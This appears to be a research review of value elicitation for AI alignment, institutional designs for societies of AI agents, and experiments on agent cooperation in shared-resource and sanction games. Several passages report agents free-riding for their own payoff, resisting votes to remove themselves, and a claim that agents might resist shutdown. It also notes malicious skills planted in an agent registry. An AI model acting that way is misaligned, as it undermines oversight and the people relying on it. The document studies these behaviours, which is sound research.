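1. **Interview.** Each participant picks a question that someone might ask ChatGPT and suggests what the answer should consider. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know which weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks about choices the participant has made in life, and what they paid attention to at the time.
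2. **Values card.** The chatbot leaves out whatever was only a means to an end and puts the rest on a card with a title. For example, "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of real interest and chances to guide users towards their passions. If an earlier participant has already produced the same value, the system offers that card instead.
3. **Judgement.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser. A wiser value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.
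4. **Graph.** If most participants agree, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one and labels it with the context.

For the question about homework, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity leads to it more effectively. They did not consider either curiosity or a healthy family environment wiser than the other, so those two are unranked in the graph.

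To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm with which Google first ranked web pages. A value scores well if high-scoring values point to it. When each value has at most one outgoing arrow, the usual version of the formula is

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × total score of the values that point to it.

Suppose three values point to A, and only A points to D. The three score 0.15 each, so A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. A would win a simple count of arrows by three to one, but D wins under PageRank. A value that few people thought of can therefore rank first. However, D wins only because of the arrow from A, so one misleading story could decide the result.

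Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The method produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants where their own value ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Separate groups who voted on one another's statements on the platform Pol.is rated their process lower.

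There was also some evidence that the graph can bring out relevant experience. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among women who had considered an abortion. It rose in PageRank as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

These results show what people thought of the process, but not how a model trained on the graph would behave or whether people would like it. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's stories may sway participants, since the system writes each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Asking people to judge equally persuasive stories in both directions would help measure this effect. The researchers were already training a model on a larger graph in 2024, but *Full-Stack Alignment* still describes guiding ChatGPT's answers with the winning values as only a possibility.

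### Who chooses the structure

A critic can object that somebody has to decide what counts as a value, and that this decision favours some people over others. For example, in one of the published interviews, a participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually gave her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that her card would not guide conversations with everyone, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians".

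Yet the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023) describes the goal as a single model that people across ideologies and cultures could all consider wise. The participant believed that one religion was true for everybody. The format had no way to record that claim, so it recorded a personal commitment instead.

Edelman and colleagues would answer that they restrict only the form of values, as grammar restricts the form of sentences. This is a good answer for slogans, which often stand for something more personal that an interview can bring out. It is less convincing here, because the participant disagreed with the form itself. Every method of collecting values, including a ballot or a list of principles, has some form, though. A designer could at least publish the statements the interviews filtered out, so outsiders could check what the format excludes.

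The filter causes another difficulty for anyone who wants to reform institutions. Klingefjord and colleagues treat a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one political arrangement over another. Looking behind such statements makes sense when deciding how to handle a boy's homework, but reformers need to know whether people agree with ideological statements such as "the city should own the power grid". A moral graph could inform that debate, though people would still need ordinary politics to settle it.

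### Five applications

Edelman and colleagues propose using thick models in five areas, the first of which is personal assistants. If a user asks for help with healthy living, an assistant could pick an easy target, such as better blood test results. Under their proposal, the assistant would instead ask what the user pays attention to when feeling healthy, which might be energy and the pleasure of moving. It would check its plans against these criteria and store them where the user can correct them.

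The second area is agents with normative competence. A moderating agent that bans users for any slur will also ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. A better moderator would learn from the community's behaviour that it accepts this use, and check whether it could justify the ban to the people affected.

In the third area, negotiation, agents would make commitments based on values. For example, an agent could commit to never leaving a smaller partner to bear a loss alone. The partner could then predict how the agent would act in a strike or a flood that their contract doesn't mention. A dishonest agent could make the same promise, so the partner would need a way to assess an agent's integrity. Edelman and colleagues leave how to do this to future research.

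For the economy, they suggest market intermediaries, which would bargain on behalf of many consumers and pay companies for the benefit they deliver. Suppose an intermediary pays Mia's platform 7 cents a day for each point on the scale in the table, on condition that the platform shows her no advertising. Friends' news would earn 56 cents a day and the clips 21. The clips earn 50 cents under the present system, so the company would earn 6 cents more a day by accepting the deal and showing her friends' news.

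Mia or someone else would have to pay about $17 a month for this. Measuring the benefit is a harder problem. Once the company's income depends on a score, the company has reason to raise that score by any means, such as asking Mia for a rating just after an old friend has written to her. The intermediary would have to keep improving its measure, as a regulator does when firms learn to meet fixed thresholds.

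Reforming AI systems and institutions together seems to need economists' tools as much as a new account of value. An early draft by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force calls the existing tools for designing institutions, including game theory and mechanism design, inadequate. But the intermediary is an example of mechanism design, because it changes what a company gains and loses. The thick model supplies a better measure of what to reward.

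The fifth area is regulation. A company's AI system might obtain permits for a large project before the people the project would displace can respond. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives that negotiate conditions for the residents at the same speed, using information about their values, perhaps from a moral graph. A representative could demand new homes nearby and show which of the residents' values support the demand. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how such a representative could stay legitimate when it acts too fast for human oversight. A mistaken delay is easier to undo than a demolition, so a more cautious design would let the representative only delay a permit until residents can decide for themselves.

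Most of this has not been implemented. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The Meaning Alignment Institute announced an experiment on market intermediaries in June 2025 and two months later looked for people to test a social app for that research. Edelman has also talked to the podcaster Jim Rutt about a "super negotiator" project to improve contract negotiation. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context* estimates that the field has the equivalent of about five full-time researchers.

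The lack of tests matters most for full-stack alignment's defining claim, that AI systems and institutions can be aligned together. The trial with 500 Americans tested only the bottom of the stack, where a system learns what people value. Nobody has yet shown that a company or a market would preserve that information once it had a reason to replace it with something easier to measure.

### Which institutions shape the training

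Reformers also need to know which institutions already influence an AI system. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a framework for finding out. It uses a theory from organisation studies, which holds that family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation each have a "logic", their own idea of what is rational and legitimate. For example, people might justify a decision by its profit in a market and by the expertise behind it in a profession.

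Sarkar and Faik apply this to the choices behind a model's training, such as who rates its answers, which principles it follows and which tests it must pass. An analyst can look for each logic in interviews or count telltale phrases such as "return on investment" in company documents. Sarkar and Faik illustrate the method with an invented university that hires a company to provide an AI tutor.

| Question | Answer for the AI tutor |
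|---|---|
| Which logics guide the decisions? | The market's, because the university competes with others, and the teaching profession's |
| Does the secondary logic really constrain decisions? | Yes |
| What could the system disrupt elsewhere? | Market thinking could spread from tutoring to research |
| What outside pressures does the organisation face? | Graduate students object to losing work and to the use of their past conversations as training data |
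| Which harms remain? | Less secure work for graduate students, and unresolved rights over their data |

The second question is whether an organisation's logic is hybrid or hijacked. In a hybrid, two logics shape what the organisation does, whereas in a hijacking it uses the language of one logic to pursue the aims of another, as when a firm talks about ethics only to enter a new market. Sarkar and Faik look for three signs of a hybrid: the secondary logic lasts, it affects core practices, and the organisation has a credible way to resolve conflicts between the two.

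Sarkar and Faik classify the university as a hybrid, partly because its contract with the company is long. But a long contract shows that the business relationship will last, not that teaching standards will shape it. In their description, the company controls the main training decisions, and internal plans mention savings on graduate labour while official statements present the tutor as a complement to human teaching. These details fit a hijacking at least as well as a hybrid. The example is hypothetical, and they leave a real case study to future work, so it isn't clear how often two analysts would agree on a classification.

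They also criticise other researchers, including Leibo and colleagues, for reducing values and norms to what individuals do. The same criticism applies to the moral graph. The participant who called abortion murder told the chatbot that she had once been pro-choice but changed her mind as her faith matured. Her card records the view she reached but not how her church may have influenced it. Sarkar and Faik's framework would draw attention to such influences, although it offers no way to judge whether they made her wiser.

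Combining the two approaches could help the university. Interviews could show what students and tutors value in teaching, and an analyst could then check whether those values affect any decision that costs money. If the company offered a cheaper version of the tutor that taught less well, the committee's response would reveal more about its priorities than its official statements do.

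## Designs for whole societies of agents

The university in Sarkar and Faik's example could rely on contracts, committees and a teaching profession that long predated its AI tutor. Agents that meet on the open internet have few institutions of their own to reform, so some researchers have tried to design a complete set for them.

### When a population counts as a society

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* lists four properties that a population of agents needs before it counts as a society:

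- **Individual objectives:** each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even against those of the group. Traders who all want profit qualify, since each wants its own. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to build one program do not.
- **Rules and governance:** the agents share rules about what they may do and how to settle conflicts.
- **Autonomy:** the agents make the decisions. Conventional trading algorithms carry out strategies that people wrote, so any society there consists of the trading firms.
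- **Scale and complexity:** many agents influence one another over a long period. Three agents haggling over a price are too few. Chatbots that serve billions of users have the scale but form no lasting relationships with one another.

By this standard, no AI agent society exists yet. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, has enough agents, but outsiders can't tell from its public posts how often the agents made their own decisions and how often their users told them what to write. This matters to designers because rules aimed at agents will achieve little if people are writing the posts.

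The properties can also conflict, since rules strict enough to prevent every dispute would leave the agents little autonomy. And a population could have all four and still harm its members or the public, so the definition is more useful for deciding what to study than what to build.

### Sixteen institutions from four functions

In *Governance by Design*, Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation asks what a society of agents needs in order to last. Ruan assigns each of Parsons's four functions to a group of institutions: the economy, politics, the community and a group that preserves values. Each group is itself a small system, so it has to perform all four functions internally. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 institutions, listed here under simplified names.

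| Group | Secures resources | Pursues goals | Holds the group together | Preserves its values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Investment | Production | Innovation | Commitment to shared standards |
| **Politics** | Funding for governance | Carrying out policy | Law-making | Constitution |
| **Community** | Forums for competing interests | Citizenship and enforcement | Courts | Criteria for membership |
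| **Values** | Certification | Socialisation of new agents | Moral community | Ultimate values |

One institution from each group illustrates Ruan's design. The production institution checks that a skill (an add-on that gives agents a new ability) works before agents rely on it. The constitution states in machine-readable form what agents may do, when people can override them, and how to amend the text. Courts hear appeals from sanctioned agents and keep a register of rulings so that later cases get the same treatment. The socialisation institution tests a new agent's behaviour before the agent enters shared spaces, and records its model and operator.

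Some of the sixteen sound alike but serve different purposes. Production checks whether a skill does what its publisher claims, while certification checks whether it is safe and fits the community's values. For example, a skill that reliably sends spam would pass the production check but fail certification.

Ruan used the scheme to assess OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and the services around it, including Moltbook and a public registry of skills. For each institution, Ruan asked whether it had infrastructure, a working mechanism, coordination with other institutions, and a basis in stated values or standards. Nine of the 16 institutions had infrastructure and three had a working mechanism, but none had coordination or a basis in values or standards. Attackers had put 1,184 malicious skills into the registry. The response was to scan for malware and hide suspect skills,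 but the attackers lost no money or standing because no institution could take either from them.

The count depends on judgement. Two trained raters agreed closely, but the total fell to 11 under a stricter reading and rose to 19 under a more generous one. Ruan's scoring is also inconsistent on law-making, which receives no points in the explanation of the method but one in the results, for an experimental voting system. The broad pattern of much infrastructure and little governance holds despite these differences. Ruan attributes it to the market, since a company can sell payment software more easily than a constitution, and predicts that other undesigned agent societies will also neglect politics and values.

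Ruan describes the claim that a society needs all sixteen institutions as a design recommendation, not an empirically validated law. Two findings would weaken it:

- an agent ecosystem keeps up cooperation and human alignment with fewer than eight of the institutions, spread over at least three groups;
- several ecosystems lack a whole group, such as the one for values, and remain stable.

Elsewhere Ruan calls the scheme an interpretive heuristic that evidence cannot falsify. The two statements are compatible because the prediction that gaps lead to failure can be false even though a way of sorting institutions can't. Testing the prediction would require a measure of human alignment and a rule for when an institution counts as present. For example, OpenClaw has nine of the sixteen institutions if infrastructure is enough, but three if an institution needs a working mechanism.

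Ruan also proposes building the institutions in stages, starting with the constitution and citizenship, followed by most of the institutions for values, then courts and law-making, and finally economic governance. Ruan warns that a half-built set can be worse than none, for instance if a community can expel agents that have nowhere to appeal. Yet the proposed order creates this situation, because it puts enforcement in the first stage and courts in the third. Limiting sanctions to short suspensions until the courts exist would reduce the danger.

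### A journal for AI researchers

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam starts from problems that groups have to solve and derives seven principles from three fields. Ostrom and other political economists explain how groups keep their members contributing. Research on collective knowledge explains how a group can cooperate well and still agree on a wrong conclusion. Organisation theory explains why tasks with conflicting incentives may need separate bodies.

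His main example is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents. Suppose an agent tries to replicate a well-known result and fails. Under Törnberg's principles, its paper would pass through the journal like this:

1. **Payment.** The agent's operator pays for the submission with credits earned by reviewing other papers.
2. **Review.** The journal chooses reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each records an assessment before seeing the others, because agents built on the same model may share its errors.
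3. **Decision.** The reviewers judge only whether the evidence supports the claim. The paper's importance affects how prominently the journal displays it, not whether it appears. Journals with limited space have tended to turn away failed replications as unimportant.
4. **Appeal.** The editor, who holds the post because of good past decisions, records the reasons for accepting or rejecting the paper. The operator can appeal to someone independent.
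5. **Correction.** Publication is provisional. If later work finds an error, the journal changes the claim's standing and links the correction to papers that relied on it.

These steps cover five principles. The other two are that people set the goals of research while agents choose the methods, and that the institution revises its rules as it learns how agents respond to them.

The credits address the same problem as the pool game, since every author benefits from careful reviewing but would rather leave the work to others. Törnberg expects some agents to write superficial reviews to collect credits, and suggests that the journal review the reviews. An example with invented numbers shows what that would take. Suppose each paper needs three reviews, each review earns one credit, and the journal checks one review in five by commissioning another, which also earns a credit and may itself face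 a check. One paper then creates work for

3 + 0.6 + 0.12 + … = 3.75 reviews.

A submission therefore has to cost 3.75 credits, or operators will earn the right to submit papers faster than the journal can find reviewers for them.

The checks also need a penalty, because an agent can write a careless review with almost no effort. Even if every check catches such a review and cancels the credit, the agent still earns an average of 0.8 credits per careless review. To make carelessness unprofitable, the journal has to take away more than 4 further credits for each one it catches, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. But a newcomer may not have 4 credits to lose, and requiring a deposit would make it harder for new operators to join.

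Törnberg also warns that choosing editors by their record may reward conformity and concentrate power among those who already have it. He therefore treats the principles as hypotheses and attaches an open question to each. For the credits, the question is when compulsory reviewing improves evaluation and when it only produces superficial compliance.

Törnberg designed and runs a not-for-profit journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which he declares as a competing interest. Agents use it through a programming interface, and it implements the five principles in the steps above. It keeps its rules in a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions and publishes a log of activities and decisions. He reports no results from it yet. MoltJournal is evidence that software can run such rules, but not that they lead to better science.

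### Sandbox economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, design a market. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether anyone planned them and by how easily events inside and outside affect each other.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
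|---|---|---|
| **Unplanned** | Agents simply join the human economy | Agents trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is impractical |
| **Planned** | Agents use their own currency, which people can exchange under supervision | Researchers test agents in a closed market |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless somebody intervenes, the agent economy will be unplanned and permeable to the human one. They compare the risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar failure among AI agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. Sealing the agent economy completely would make it useless, because agents have to buy things that people want. A separate currency is a compromise, since regulators could monitor or limit its exchange for ordinary money.

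No single company can make the whole economy less permeable. A company that connects its agents to ordinary payment systems may win customers, while everyone shares the added risk. The designers of a sandbox therefore face a collective action problem and don't yet have an institution to solve it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest allocating the sandbox's scarce resources, such as computing time, through auctions based on Dworkin's work on equality. Every user starts with the same amount of currency, and agents bid on their users' behalf. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

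Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units each, and their agents bid for a fast computing slot and access to a dataset. The slot is worth 90 to Ana and 50 to Ben, and the dataset is worth 30 to Ana and 70 to Ben. If each price rises until one bidder drops out, Ana gets the slot for 50 and Ben gets the dataset for 30.

| | Value of own result | Value of the other's result |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 90 + 50 left over = 140 | 30 + 70 = 100 |
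| **Ben** | 70 + 70 left over = 140 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

Neither envies the other. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly, and equal budgets do not prevent this. If Ana's agent can predict Ben's limit, it might push the price of the dataset up to 69, leaving Ben less to spend in the next auction. His result is now worth 70 + 31 = 101 to him, and hers is still worth 100 to her. The outcome passes the envy test even though her agent has left him 39 units worse off. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or does not want one to take part.

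Equal budgets work only if each person has one account, since someone with ten accounts would start with 1,000 units instead of 100. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want users to prove that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or confirmation from people already trusted in the system. Each agent would also have a permanent digital identifier that works on every platform, and its reputation would consist of signed certificates. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller had completed its past deals. A buyer's agent could verify the signature, but the certificate's reliability would still depend on the marketplace that issued it.

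Because agents trade too fast for people to follow, software would monitor the market and flag suspicious activity. A second automated system could freeze an account or a transaction while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

### What each design leaves open

The designs differ in how much they fix in advance and in what could count against them.

| Design | What it specifies | What it leaves to the agents | What would count against it |
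|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance by Design* | Sixteen functions and an order for building them | Informal norms, which institutions then channel and people oversee | Stable, aligned ecosystems that lack many of the institutions |
| *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* | Seven principles, with example rules for a journal | Hypotheses, research methods and how to coordinate | Similar groups of agents that do as well without a given rule |
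| Tomašev and colleagues | Equal budgets, auctions, identity checks and layers of oversight | What to bid for and whom to deal with | Pilot markets that turn out unfair or unstable |

Törnberg's rules are the easiest to test, because a researcher can give the same agents the same task with and without the credits. A failure would be evidence against that version of the credits, though a defender could keep the principle and propose another. Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy or sharing water among farms. These pilots could reveal unfair bidding, but they would be weaker evidence about a financial crisis, which may only develop when many markets are connected.

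The proposals also disagree about who should answer for harm. Törnberg holds the person or organisation that operates an agent accountable. Ruan would link each agent to a human principal and require a deposit that the principal can lose. Tomašev and colleagues would let the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, as it treats a company. That helps when nobody can trace the harm to one agent, but the group can pay damages only if it has assets or insurance.

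A common objection to designs like Ruan's is that they list functions without specifying which rules perform them. An agent society's court could be a jury, an appointed panel or a language model. Under Ruan's assessment, a court would get credit for having published procedures, documented cases and a dedicated purpose, even if it always sided with the platform's owner. Ruan also does not specify the values, so the same design could be used with the European Union's fundamental rights or China's core socialist values.

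Ruan replies that designers can use the list to decide what to build, then use mechanism design to make each institution robust. Without the list, they might perfect a few institutions and overlook the rest. This is a good defence of the list as a check for omissions. In the pool game, designers using it would notice that an agent fined by mistake has nowhere to appeal. But they can't determine from the list whether four agents need a court or only a second look at the records, and it gives no reason to prefer one kind of court to another.

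More specific designs avoid this objection but cover less. Törnberg's rule about judging soundness separately from importance suits a journal, but it has no obvious equivalent in a market for hotel rooms. Dworkin's auction determines who gets the computing time, but not who may change the size of the budgets.

Ruan's list can still expose gaps in the narrower designs. MoltJournal has a constitution and rules for reviewing, editing and correction, but it does not implement the principle on revising the rules. Checking the journal against the sixteen institutions would show that law-making needs attention, but not whether that power should go to Törnberg, the operators who submit papers, or the scientists who rely on the results.

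## Do institutions built for people work on AI agents?

Törnberg took his journal's principles from research on how people cooperate, but he does not assume they will work on agents. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, he points out that human institutions often rely on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent.

Others expect the rules that sustain cooperation among people to sustain it among agents, because such rules work through payoffs. *Institutional AI* takes this view furthest, predicting that sanctions will work whatever an agent's internal preferences. Language models have also learned from human writing, which is full of people keeping promises and returning favours, so they may respond to familiar institutions much as people do.

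Sceptics reply that rules depend on the people who live under them. A farmer in Törbel did not want to lose money, and he had to go on living beside any neighbours he cheated. Each neighbour could also judge his excuses independently. An agent may lack all of this. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that designers cannot easily supply what is missing. An agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

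### A lake shared by five agents

An early test included no sanctions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

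The agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would need to catch 12 each again.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two other resources with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, while most models never did. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. Agents also lasted longer when the researchers told them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), included the sustainable amount, so it may have helped the agents with arithmetic as much as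 with ethics.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33%. In one run the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they had no way to fine or expel it.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave newer models that power. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. After each harvest, agents can propose laws, which they write as short programs. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority stays in force. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. This is how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

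| | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5% | 5% |
| Too few for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement when fish were plentiful could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, lawmaking hardly helped. The lake eventually yielded 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not for five. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but across all three settings only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the test showed who would be removed.

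A reserve helped groups avoid this choice. In some runs the group started with 100 units in a treasury, enough to cover a shortage of 7 units for 14 rounds. Survival rose to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting agents reason for longer also raised survival to 27.5%, but every group that survived this way removed at least one member.

Voting therefore did little to help groups that could survive only if somebody lost. This does not show that agents differ from people, because Rehm had no group of people play the same game, and villagers might also refuse to exile a neighbour.

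### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* does allow a comparison with people, because it adapts an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). Its game resembles the pool game. Seven agents play 15 rounds, and each gets 20 tokens per round. Agents first choose between a group whose members can sanction one another and a group whose members cannot. Each group has its own pool, again with a multiplier of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gives a rewarded member 1 token or takes 3 from a punished member.

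If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, one that withholds its 20 tokens gains about 15.4, because it gives up only its share of the return on them (20 × 1.6 / 7, or about 4.6). If each of the other six members spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18, which is enough to deter it. But each member keeps more tokens if it leaves the punishing to the others.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
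|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The Llama agents contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone, so it is unclear whether the institution made them cooperate. They may have been disposed to contribute anyway, and to favor a group that let them reward each other. Researchers could test this by running the game again without the option to sanction.

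Reasoning models such as o3-mini and o1-mini, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, generally contributed less. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less, and it sometimes explained that free-riding maximised its own payoff. The researchers concluded that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation. They ran these tests in early 2025, with only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort.

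The division is less clear among newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Without any institution, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and Gemini did so with its reasoning on or off. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. However, Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* received no goal. This difference could explain part of the change.

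### Reputation, contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues then tested the same models with several institutions. On the scale below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Institution | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Agents meet a new partner each round and see its record | 23% to 32% |
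| Repetition | Agents keep the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents may let a program with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

A contract can remove the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

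Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these institutions, so the theory does not predict such a wide gap between reputation and contracts. One explanation is that a contract or a mediator works within a single encounter, whereas reputation works only if agents read records sensibly and care about future partners. The models read records badly, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, even though this should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues contrast the models' behavior with an earlier experiment suggesting that people give more when their reputation is at stake than when they deal with the same partner again.

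The finding supports the sceptics' view of reputation, but copying did not cause it, because every agent kept its identity throughout. The problem may also be easier to correct than a missing identity, since developers could train models to use records better. The success of contracts supports the view that agents cooperate when a rule gives cooperation the higher payoff, at least if their instructions tell them to care about the payoff. In a simulation where users switched to whichever models earned most, cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to nearly 100%.

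### Names that agents can discard

None of these games let an agent abandon its record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models what happens when it can. An agent with a good, well-established reputation attracts business. At any time it can keep working honestly, or take what clients have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation or a new name.

Suppose an agent earns 50 units a month for looking after 1,000 units of its clients' money. If it steals the money and needs ten months to win new clients, it gains 1,000 and loses 500 in earnings. Reputation alone will deter the theft only if winning new clients takes more than 20 months. A better reputation gives the agent more future earnings to lose, but it also brings in more money that the agent could steal.

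Gatta and colleagues consider adding a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In this example, a stake of more than 500 would be enough. But honest agents would have to tie up the same amount, and in the model this cost could change how much effort they put into their work.

Suspensions also fail when agents can get new names cheaply. If an agent in the pool game can return the next round under a new name for 2 units, it can withhold every time and keep 22 − 2 = 20 a round, against 16 for contributing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses remedies such as putting new agents on probation, making identities non-transferable and letting agents inherit their creator's reputation. One round of probation outside the pool would make cheating unprofitable here, because the agent would get 22 + 10 − 2 = 30 over two rounds, against 32 for contributing in both. But each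 honest newcomer would also lose 6 units while waiting to join.

Another remedy is to tie each agent to a person or company, as Ruan and Törnberg propose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that a trusted intermediary could protect privacy by holding the names and releasing them only when necessary, much as internet providers can share information about their users in a criminal investigation. The fine then falls on someone who minds losing money and cannot be copied, which seems to be the strongest answer to the copying problem. This remedy fails when nobody can trace the operator or when the operator is beyond the platform's reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says such schemes are too new for anyone to know whether they will work at scale.

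*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that linking an AI agent to a human, which it calls "thin" identity, is not enough because agents will pursue goals in ways their owners cannot predict. It says the law will also need "thick" identity, which means picking out agents with stable, coherent goals and holding the agents themselves accountable. Current models may not be stable enough for this.

### Fear of loss and independent judgement

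Some of Rehm's results suggest that agents do try to avoid being removed. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own removal law when it turned out to remove them than when it removed another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B agents approved their own law 85% of the time when it named another agent and 3% of the time when it named them.

But this preference is easy to change. Rehm also asked models to vote on a fixed removal law and added short notes to the prompt, such as one about duty to the community or one about acting in one's own interest. Approval of the agent's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence. A penalty that deters an agent may therefore stop working when somebody edits the agent's instructions. People's attitudes to loss also depend on how others describe it, but a designer can usually assume that a farmer wants to keep his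 cows.

Independent judgement matters most in courts, panels and votes. If three judges each decide wrongly in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8%. Three copies of one judge that make the same mistakes will still be wrong in 10%. This is why Törnberg wants a journal to choose reviewers from different model families where possible.

Copies may find it easier to cooperate, though. If all four agents in the pool game run on one model and read the same instructions, they will usually make the same choice, so most likely everyone gets 16 or everyone gets 10. An agent that recognised this would have a reason to contribute that a person among strangers lacks. All five agents in a GovSim run use the same model, so GovSim's survival rates may overstate how well mixed groups would do.

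### Changing one rule at a time

Human societies differ in their members, wealth and history as well as in their rules, which makes it hard to tell what any one rule does. Törnberg recommends experiments with matched populations, in which researchers give the same models the same task and resources and change only the rules. They can also vary two rules at once to see whether one weakens the other. He wants researchers to measure both what a group achieves and whether it stays within its mandate, because a rule could improve one while worsening the other.

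Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, ran such an experiment with 33,924 games. Three agents hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines who is eliminated, and Chen varied only that rule. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated under three of the five rules.

| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone | The poorest agent each round | The richest agent each round |
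|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 46% | 58% |

Changing the rule shifted the share of agents eliminated by at least 22 percentage points in all seven models. But eliminating the richest was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A matched experiment can therefore isolate a rule's effect on one model, but it has to be repeated when the model changes. Chen recommends repeating it and would approve a rule only for a particular model and setting.

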